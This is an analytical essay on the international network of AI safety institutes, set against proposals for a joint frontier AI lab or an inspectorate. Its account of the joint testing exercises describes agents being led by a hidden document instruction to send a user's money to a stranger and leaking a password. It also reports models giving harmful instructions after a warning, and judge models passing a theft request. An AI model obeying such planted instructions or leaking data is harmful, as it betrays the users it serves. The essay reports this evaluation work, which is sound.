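# The international network of AI safety institutes as an alternative to a joint AI lab

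## What the network of AI safety institutes is, and what a joint lab would be

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a forum in which government bodies from nine countries and the European Union compare their methods for testing advanced AI models and share research on the risks. Its members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. A safety institute here means any government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its official name, since these names change often. The network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

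The network's members test AI together but leave building it to companies, and most of the leading companies are in the United States and China. Some people want states to build AI together in a joint lab, which would pool several governments' money, computing power and staff to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Others want an international inspectorate that could check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities.

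A government could support all three, and some proposals combine two of them, but they start from different views of the problem. Shared tests may satisfy someone who thinks governments mainly lack knowledge of what the models can do, but even good tests will not satisfy someone who thinks the problem is who owns the models.

### What a safety institute does

The British government set up the first institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce on large AI models announced that April. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The United States announced an institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February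 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its official page now uses a newer name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The British and American institutes differed a good deal in size early on. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper found that these two and the Japanese institute were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They left the rest of AI policy to other agencies.

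The institutes' main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a beginner through a step in making a pathogen. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. Ministers can use such measurements to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay in a few companies' hands.

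*How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024), written for the trade association techUK, lists two functions besides evaluation, foundational safety research and information exchange. The research at the UK institute includes work on safeguards (ways to stop a model from helping with misuse), alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend) and control (limiting the damage if alignment fails). The institute also shares what it learns with policymakers, companies, researchers and allied governments.

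Unlike a regulator, a safety institute that finds a model dangerous cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or hand the model over for more tests (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026). *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws a hopeful comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and awards them stars. Manufacturers advertise the stars, so safety becomes a selling point. But the agency can also order a recall, so the comparison makes the institutes look more powerful than they are. The European Union's member of the network, the AI Office, does have powers of that sort, because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as doing much of what a safety institute does.

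A developer trains frontier models and sells access to them, while an institute studies models that others have trained. An institute therefore needs the developer's consent to study closed models, above all for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its release. CAISI obtains this consent through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind that provide for pre-deployment testing, according to NIST.

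### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institutes first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum to collaborate closely, and the United States opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on evaluation tools. The United Kingdom also made arrangements with Canada and France.

A wider arrangement came out of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said that cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, creating evaluations and data sets jointly, and setting up shared technical resources. Some of these steps were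 quite ambitious. Joint monitoring of incidents, for example, would require governments to tell one another when something had gone wrong. But the signatories set no goals, deadlines or mechanisms, and the CSIS analysts spent much of their paper asking what the network was supposed to achieve and by when.

The network launched on 20 and 21 November 2024 at a technical meeting in San Francisco hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the participants that "advancing as quickly as possible, just because we can" was not the smart thing to do. The United States became the first chair. The official fact sheet, which NIST released on the opening day, also covers a first joint test of a model and a joint statement on risk assessment. In that statement, the members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent,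 comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They left the details of how to do this to later meetings.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priorities, research, testing, guidance and inclusion, in its founding document, a mission statement of about a page. The members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the scientific community and to share the most relevant results. They also plan to work towards common best practices for testing, which could include joint exercises and sharing results from domestic tests. Guidance means shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results. Inclusion means giving information and technical tools to countries in all regions and at all levels of development, so that more of them can take part.

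Each of the four paragraphs opens with "we plan" and contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The document does not oblige members to test a particular model, hand over results or act on findings. The members did not provide for a budget, a secretariat, a voting rule or a procedure for admitting new members, and they left questions of governance and structure to the San Francisco meeting. They also did not mention building a model together. They describe their institutes as "technical organisations" that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions, and such organisations can join a forum like this without asking their parliaments for new powers.

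The funding announced at the launch was similarly modest. Governments and philanthropic funders pledged a little over $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Counting all four years of South Korea's commitment, the total is closer to $17 million. The fact sheet describes no common fund. Australia's share was for its national science agency, South Korea's for its own institute's programme, and the American share for work in countries that receive US development aid.

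### Who belongs and who stands outside

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the AI Security Institute's account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten. Members completed their first joint guidance document at that meeting. They were at different stages when the network launched. Singapore had assigned the role to an existing research centre. Shortly before the launch, the CSIS analysts found that Canada and South Korea had announced plans for institutes and that France, Kenya and Australia were likely to follow.

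Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members of the network. The member list that the US government confirmed in September 2024 included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, although as EU states both are represented through the AI Office. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create a German institute, and on 30 June the AI Security Institute published a joint statement in which the British and German governments promised to work together on advanced AI safety. Wählisch reports that by September four German cities were competing to host the new institute, and that the government had not yet settled its mandate or said which authority would act on its findings.

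Wählisch counts India among the countries that have established a safety institute, but India is not on the network's list. It has still hosted the members. According to NIST (2026), the network's discussions continued at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

China's absence matters most because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese government took part in the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but was not among the network's initial members a year later, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. A "Chinese AI Safety Network" existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not establish that it did any work its participating institutions would not have done anyway. CAISI evaluates Chinese models, including DeepSeek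 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST. It needs no one's permission because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The network's members can therefore learn a fair amount about Chinese models after release. But the network gives them no channel for learning what a Chinese lab has trained and not yet released, or for agreeing with Beijing on what a worrying test result would be.

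### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Advocates of going further than the network often call for a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines alone, and each member state has one vote on its council. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, publicly proposed an AI counterpart in Geneva in 2017. The phrase has since been used for at least four different institutions. When the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) announced a debate on the idea, the organisers asked whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research, and whether it should be one site, a distributed network or merely a way of sharing costs.

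Some people see a joint lab as a public counterweight to technology companies. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has argued since 2018 for a *CERN for AI* that would combine publicly owned and operated infrastructure with research and early-stage development. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the hope that such a lab would give researchers who want to work on problems of public benefit an alternative to working for a technology company. In this view, training a frontier model would be secondary.

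Others envision a joint lab that would study and test models but not build them. It would produce benchmarks, auditing tools and data sets that companies have too little reason to pay for. The network's members already do similar work, though across several sites and with much smaller budgets, so supporters of this kind of lab have no real disagreement with the network except over its size. The lab would also have the same difficulty getting access to models. Chatham House observes that, without frontier models of its own, it would depend on what companies chose to share unless the law required them to share more.

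In Brussels the phrase has mostly meant shared European resources, especially computing power. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed to "pool all of our resources" in a European AI Research Council, citing CERN as the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* welcomed the plan as a way to catch up with the United States and China. Some of the phrase's earliest users object to the resulting initiatives. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens insist on a single research centre and say that spreading computing investments across the continent is not enough. CLAIRE, now Cairne, lists six attributes behind CERN's success, including a founding treaty, purely public funding, and independence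 from industry and from any one government. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in the outlet Science Business, compares the Commission's initiatives with that list and concludes that none of them follows the CERN model.

The fourth meaning is the joint lab. It is the only true alternative to the network, because it is the only one in which states would develop frontier models themselves. Unlike CERN, which produces findings that anyone may read, a joint lab would produce a file of model weights that a spy could copy and a member state could put to military use. The partners would therefore have to agree on who holds the file and who decides about its release.

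Supporters of a joint lab disagree about whether it should compete with the companies or replace them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) favours competing. It argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable states other than the United States and China, could produce frontier models and is essential to those states' sovereignty. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European lab of this type, costing €30 to 35 billion over three years, some three thousand times the pledges at San Francisco. Such a lab would add a developer without replacing the existing ones.

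The other type of lab would absorb existing AI development. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, likens AI development today to a world in which one person puts up each building alone, without the time or expertise to do it well, because the law or mutual distrust keeps builders from working together. On that view, competition itself is the hazard, and adding another competitor would not help. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a scheme in which a single facility would carry out all frontier training runs, alongside an inspectorate. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import AI chips in large numbers. The facility would achieve little without such controls, because a company could still buy the chips and train a model elsewhere.

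## The case for sharing tests and safety research but not development

The main distinction in this debate, between joint safety research and joint development, is older than the institutes. A few months before the first one opened, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described two bodies that states might set up. An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies' models to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop cutting-edge systems and distribute them to its members. The network resembles a much smaller Safety Project, and a joint lab would be close to the Collaborative.

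Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, saw two obstacles to a joint safety project. First, it would need access to companies' models, and companies have good reason to refuse. Researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights, train another model to imitate its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Second, the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can best understand the systems they are trying to make safe. Dual appointments could ease the staffing problem. The access problem is smaller for some kinds of research. Evaluators can do much of their work by sending a model questions and reading its answers, while researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

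The joint developer's problem is harder to solve, because it must give its members powerful systems to make joining worthwhile, and a general-purpose system that powerful is also worth stealing or misusing. Ho and colleagues doubted that a Collaborative could spread the benefits widely without spreading dangerous technology too. The simplest argument for sharing only tests is that a government that obtains a test of hacking skill still has to build a system that can hack, whereas one that obtains such a system's weights already has it. Ho and colleagues did not recommend research without development, however, and left open whether either body would work.

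### What rivals can do together

Another argument is that even rivals can cooperate on safety research. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This was in the early 1960s, when the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both sides gained from fewer accidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) discusses this case and examines which parts of AI safety resemble it. American researchers already write more AI safety papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from any other country, though the two governments have cooperated far less.

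Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work, asking whether cooperation in each would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage. Cooperation looked easier on verification (technical ways to check a claim, for example about how much computing power went into training a model) and on written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. It looked harder on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

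Sharing evaluation methods carries some risk because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how dangerous it could be. The techniques for this, called elicitation, can also improve a rival's systems. For instance, telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to track progress. These risks mostly disappear if the partners test for problems such as biased or false content, and they are smaller for a jointly written set of questions than for a joint exercise with privileged access to models.

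This finding weakens the case for the network as the form of cooperation that rivals can accept. The network's main activity is evaluation, which is one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification, which an inspectorate would need, is one of the easier ones. The need to cooperate with rivals is therefore a better argument for common definitions and guidance than for joint testing. Joint testing is easier among allies, which most of the network's members are.

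### Speed, cost and power

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call attempts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to a technology that changes so fast. They prefer many overlapping forums, like the internet, where traffic finds another route if one connection fails. Their best example of a forum acting quickly is the G7 group of rich democracies, which adopted a code of conduct for AI developers about a year after the release of ChatGPT. Another 49 governments have since joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD has developed a way for companies to report how they apply it.

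The network's early history fits this account. Its founders went from a statement in Seoul to a launch in San Francisco in six months, without a treaty or the billions that a joint lab would need. But the members did not complete their first joint guidance until twenty months after the launch. Kerry and colleagues also argue against proposals for a central regulator, so their argument applies less to a joint lab. They concede that the internet is a mixed precedent, since its engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

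A network also adds no competitor to the race to develop frontier AI. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are unlikely to advance frontier capabilities directly, because testers measure systems without improving them, although developers sometimes chase benchmark scores. And a network creates no single body whose capture would give someone control of a frontier model. Kerry and colleagues make a related point in praising arrangements with no single point of failure.

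This argument will persuade someone who worries about a new public monopoly, but sharing only tests and safety research would leave the companies as powerful as they are now. Ho and colleagues even suggest that a neutral coalition with its own strong AI might ease a race between states, because falling behind would then harm each of them less.

### What the institutes can safely tell one another

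Even a network that only shares tests has to decide which information to pass on. The British and American institutes have the most to share, because they have frontier developers in their own countries. Thurnherr (2025) proposes a procedure they could use to decide what to share in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

The institute first considers whether sharing a piece of information would be useful. Sharing can bring the institutes closer to agreement about risks, which spares companies conflicting demands and gives them less reason to move to the most lenient country. It can also build trust and let other institutes take over part of the work. If sharing would bring none of these benefits, there is little reason to do it. Otherwise, the institute asks whether the information includes company secrets and whether a leak could speed up the development of AI capabilities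 or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute shares the information. If the answer to either is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a close ally. It decides less certain cases individually.

| Proposed treatment | Kinds of information | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents | Less duplicated work, common terms | Low |
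| Decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of capabilities; detailed evaluation methods; test results for models already released | A common picture of current models; more institutes able to test them | Leaked methods could help someone draw out a dangerous capability; companies may object |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; weights and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Earlier warning, more trust | Theft of models or secrets; companies may stop cooperating |

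Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and the categories coarse. She also warns that, even if nothing leaks, institutes that share everything may all adopt the same methods and miss the same things. In a 2026 paper on what evaluators should publish, the Canadian institute took a similar position on sensitive material. According to the AI Security Institute, the paper recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding test questions on chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber dangers and insights into how to get around a model's safeguards.

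The proposal is sensible for an institute that depends on companies' goodwill, but it makes the network much less useful. A foreign government would most like to know what a model can do before its own citizens can use it, and Thurnherr would withhold this from all but close allies. The other members would learn how to test a new model, and perhaps later how it had performed.

### The three joint tests

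The remaining argument is that common methods make results comparable, so one institute can rely on another's findings. The members' joint testing exercises are the best evidence of how much progress they have made towards this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published exercises as of November 2026. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in 2024, using two sets of testing software, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Nine members took part in each of the two later exercises. The United States took part in neither, although the third exercise used an American version of one of the tests.

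*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan independently repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

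Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were strongest on intellectual property and weakest against deliberate attempts to break them. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. These results are only indicative, because each language was tested in a single run and most had few annotators.

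The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest so far. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that could still lead the agent to do harm. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one included a password, or read a document with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

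The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks across languages, and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the models and topics differed, but they think agents may well be harder to make safe.

But a failed task did not always mean dangerous behaviour. On harmless tasks, the testers also failed agents that refused or could not use their tools, and such failures were common. Trouble with tools could also make a model look safer. The Canadian testers found that the smaller model scored better in Farsi than in English on tests for leaks of sensitive information. Agents that attempted harmful tasks in Farsi often completed only part of them because they struggled with the tools. The Canadians expect models to become less safe in Farsi as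 their Farsi improves, but a government that read only the pass rates could conclude the opposite.

Judgments of the results also differed. Depending on the language, one of the two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess.

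The UK institute led the other part of the exercise, on hacking. It ran two open models through 119 puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. Australia did the same, as did the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three first ran the same baseline and then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affect a score.

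Most of them mattered little. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before the testers cut it off produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse and did not affect the other. (The key findings in Seah and colleagues' report name the wrong model, but the detailed results are correct.) Faults in the tests mattered more. The testers found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute working alone might have blamed such failures on the model's lack of ability and reported the model as less dangerous than it was.

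The exercises support the argument for common methods, mainly by showing how unreliable results are without them. They give less support to the idea that a network spreads power evenly. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya went from annotating answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks in the third. But the researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in either exercise, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to check the first two.

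Adan and colleagues list no joint exercise from 2026, but two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, continued the work on a smaller scale. They had noticed in the third exercise that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. They tested this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

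### From measurements to decisions

The guidance that the members completed in July 2026 addresses many of the problems they had run into. It covers how outside evaluators can define what they want to find out, choose a suitable test, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and track down faults. The AI Security Institute presents it as a complement to existing American guidance from NIST. In a separate paper, the Singaporean institute explains how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone.

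The French institute's paper recommends that evaluators short of time and money first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. These questions are also worth asking about the network itself, because comparable measurements help only if someone acts on them.

The testers were the ones who acted on the joint exercises. After the second, they added another judge model and stopped showing annotators the judge's verdicts alongside their own work. After the third, Singapore and Korea looked further into leaks. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which results belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs. That was reasonable for exercises meant to improve methods, but no customer or regulator could use the results to choose or challenge a particular model.

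Technical standards could let the network influence decisions without giving it new powers. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes are well placed to help write them because they have technical staff and the standing of a government body, and already work across borders. Standards are usually voluntary but can become binding when lawmakers refer to them. The EU's AI Act relies on standards in this way, and Kerry and colleagues note that it strongly favors international ones.

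The difficulty is that the main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, works slowly, and such bodies typically revise a standard every five years. Fort therefore suggests that different groups of countries take on different tasks. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the European Union, including most of the network's members) could move fast on issues such as safety thresholds for frontier models, but other countries would have less reason to see the result as legitimate. A group that included China could agree on basics such as how to respond to an incident. A worldwide body would be the slowest but would have the most legitimacy.

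The case for sharing only tests and research is thus strongest for a government that can already compel developers to act but lacks reliable evidence on what to require of them. The European Union is in that position. A member without such powers gets better evidence but has to persuade someone else to use it, which is why advocates of an inspectorate want to combine measurement with enforcement.

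## The case for a joint lab, and the case for an inspectorate with powers

Supporters of a joint lab and supporters of an inspectorate agree that testing other people's models leaves governments in too weak a position.

### Why governments might want their own models

Testers without models of their own depend on developers for access. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, notes that researchers who study the inner workings of AI either do so inside a company or use open models somewhat behind the best ones. A joint lab could let scientists from anywhere study its most capable models through special interfaces or on its premises, without publishing the weights. Companies' experts could also try to break one another's models, which they rarely get to do before a product goes on sale. Chatham House suggests the more modest role of brokering access to several companies' models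 so that researchers could compare them.

A joint lab can guarantee access only to its own models. A government worried about a company's next release would still need the company's consent or a law to examine it. Researchers can already study the weights of fairly recent open models, but not those of the newest models. A joint lab would change that only if its own models were the newest.

Advocates also argue that safety research needs frontier-scale computing power and scarce experts. The Centre for Future Generations quotes OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems, and says that Europe's existing computing programmes are too small and scattered for frontier work. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, which may not be the most advanced one. Ho and colleagues' worry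 about drawing safety researchers away from the companies also applies to a joint lab that competed with those companies. A lab that absorbed them would avoid the problem, because the models would move along with the people.

The most ambitious claim for a joint lab is that pooling could end the race. Several companies now have models of similar ability, so any that pauses to fix a safety problem risks falling behind. Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of the others could take its time, and that smaller rivals could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply the idea to the two leading states in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, urging them to jointly back the world's best lab.

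Such a lead would be hard to keep unless other developers slowed down or stopped. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* accepts this and proposes a single facility for advanced development, with a moratorium everywhere else. It argues that a system may improve so fast during training that controls on finished systems come too late.

### Brundage's plan

Brundage's coalition of companies and countries would start small and proceed in four overlapping steps. The first would be security, because any capabilities the coalition developed before then would probably be stolen. Members would design and build chips and data centres that meet the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Removing a model's weights should require a visible decision involving many people. Each staff member might know only some of the lab's technical secrets, so that one defector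 could not give them all away.

Next, the companies would pool their safety research, merge their safety policies into one and agree on a plan for building more capable systems. Brundage wants a public debate on how much risk to accept, for example whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable in order to reach the next level of capability.

Only then would members combine computing power, engineers and secrets to develop AI well beyond human intelligence, with tests at agreed milestones. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step and expects progress to speed up, partly because each company knows things the others do not. Finally, the lab would spread the benefits through remote access, weaker versions of its models, secure local data centres and some open releases.

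The order is sensible, but the plan does not stop companies from advancing while the coalition works on security and safety, so companies might build very dangerous systems before the lab is ready for them. Brundage also leaves the question of commercial rights open and is unsure how to handle military uses. He presents the plan as a sketch and thinks the lack of detailed proposals is the main obstacle to support.

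### Who would control the lab

Putting the most capable models in one place could give whoever runs it enormous power. Brundage proposes to centralise the models but spread out decision-making, and to require broad approval for the most important decisions. A country with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the lab down, so he suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people.

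Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes such an arrangement, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would found the project with eight allies and hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Decisions to release weights or deploy a model would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

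The American majority is meant to persuade Washington to join, and the split weights and switches are meant to stop it from taking over. It is doubtful that these safeguards would hold, since half the computing power would be in the United States. Forethought tentatively favours the project, but its main worries include bureaucracy and concentrated power.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, compares a joint lab with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and covers how the lab would protect its secrets and respond to a global threat. It draws lessons from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. These laboratories are a good precedent for handling something that must not escape, but a poor one for restricting the work to a single lab,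 because many countries run their own.

An earlier CIGI proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would establish the lab's exclusivity by treaty. States would leave low-risk AI alone and license riskier systems under common standards. They would allow very high-risk AI only inside the joint lab and prohibit anything that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. The lab would therefore need something like an inspectorate to tell whether a company was doing very high-risk work elsewhere.

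### The European blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) offers the most detailed plan for a lab that would compete with the companies. The lab would study how to make AI interpretable and reliable, turn promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and work on hardware. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as at ARPA, the American agency known for high-risk research. In-house teams would do work that needs close cooperation or tight security.

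A board of member states would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the lab was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area states, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG recommends setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that EU law already provides for. The EU, member states and private partners would fund the lab, which would also earn income from licences and renting out computing power.

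The lab would cost an estimated €10 to 12 billion a year. The blueprint reports that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. CFG replies that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, so the richest developer will not necessarily win. This is a fair argument that Europe could build good models, but a weaker one for safety, because a lab that has to catch up and earn licence fees would face some of the same pressures as a company.

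### What Europe has actually launched

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission took a much smaller step on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research lab. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the lab as non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start to work in the second quarter of 2027.

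Reports differ on whether EFAI will be a frontier developer. Telecompaper says it will work on frontier models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) says it will explore new designs, such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million hours of computing time a year on GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI. That would equal about 11,400 GPUs running around the clock, but the figure is uncertain because AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report.

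The private money averages €160 million a year. *Frontier AI Initiative*, CFG's comment on plans for a non-profit with a similar public-private structure, cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI is therefore unlikely to match the leading companies by building larger versions of what they already have. Looking for a different and perhaps cheaper design is a reasonable bet for a lab of its size.

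EFAI's founders say they want sovereign European research. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) likewise presents the project as a way to stop relying on American and Chinese technology. EFAI thus looks like a research project with an industrial purpose. It might produce useful safety research, but it gives the network's testers no new access to American or Chinese models and does not change the race between the developers of those models. It also emphasizes open research, whereas Brundage's plan puts security first.

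### Why enforcement might matter more than research

Many advocates of an inspectorate think that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and the political will for it, which more research will not provide. This is an argument against both the network and a joint lab. A testing institute that cannot act on its findings does little to change companies' incentives. A new joint lab would probably be two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused, and persuading them to pause and merge would be harder than setting up a new institution. On this view, states should agree on limits that no developer may cross (red lines) and then create a body to verify compliance.

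Company leaders have given the idea of an inspectorate some support. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an institution like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement mechanisms. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. None of these statements commits a company or a government to admit inspectors. Hassabis has also said that the world will need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research, so his support does not settle the choice between an inspectorate and a joint lab.

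Advocates point to precedents for agreeing on principles before working out the details. The EU passed its AI Act before defining every technical threshold, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer preceded the binding cuts of the Montreal Protocol. The nuclear case fits less well, because states founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty set the most important limits the agency's inspectors now verify.

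Enforcement also depends on research. A limit on a model's capabilities is only as good as the test for them, and an inspector using tests as faulty as some of the network's hacking puzzles could clear a dangerous model. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

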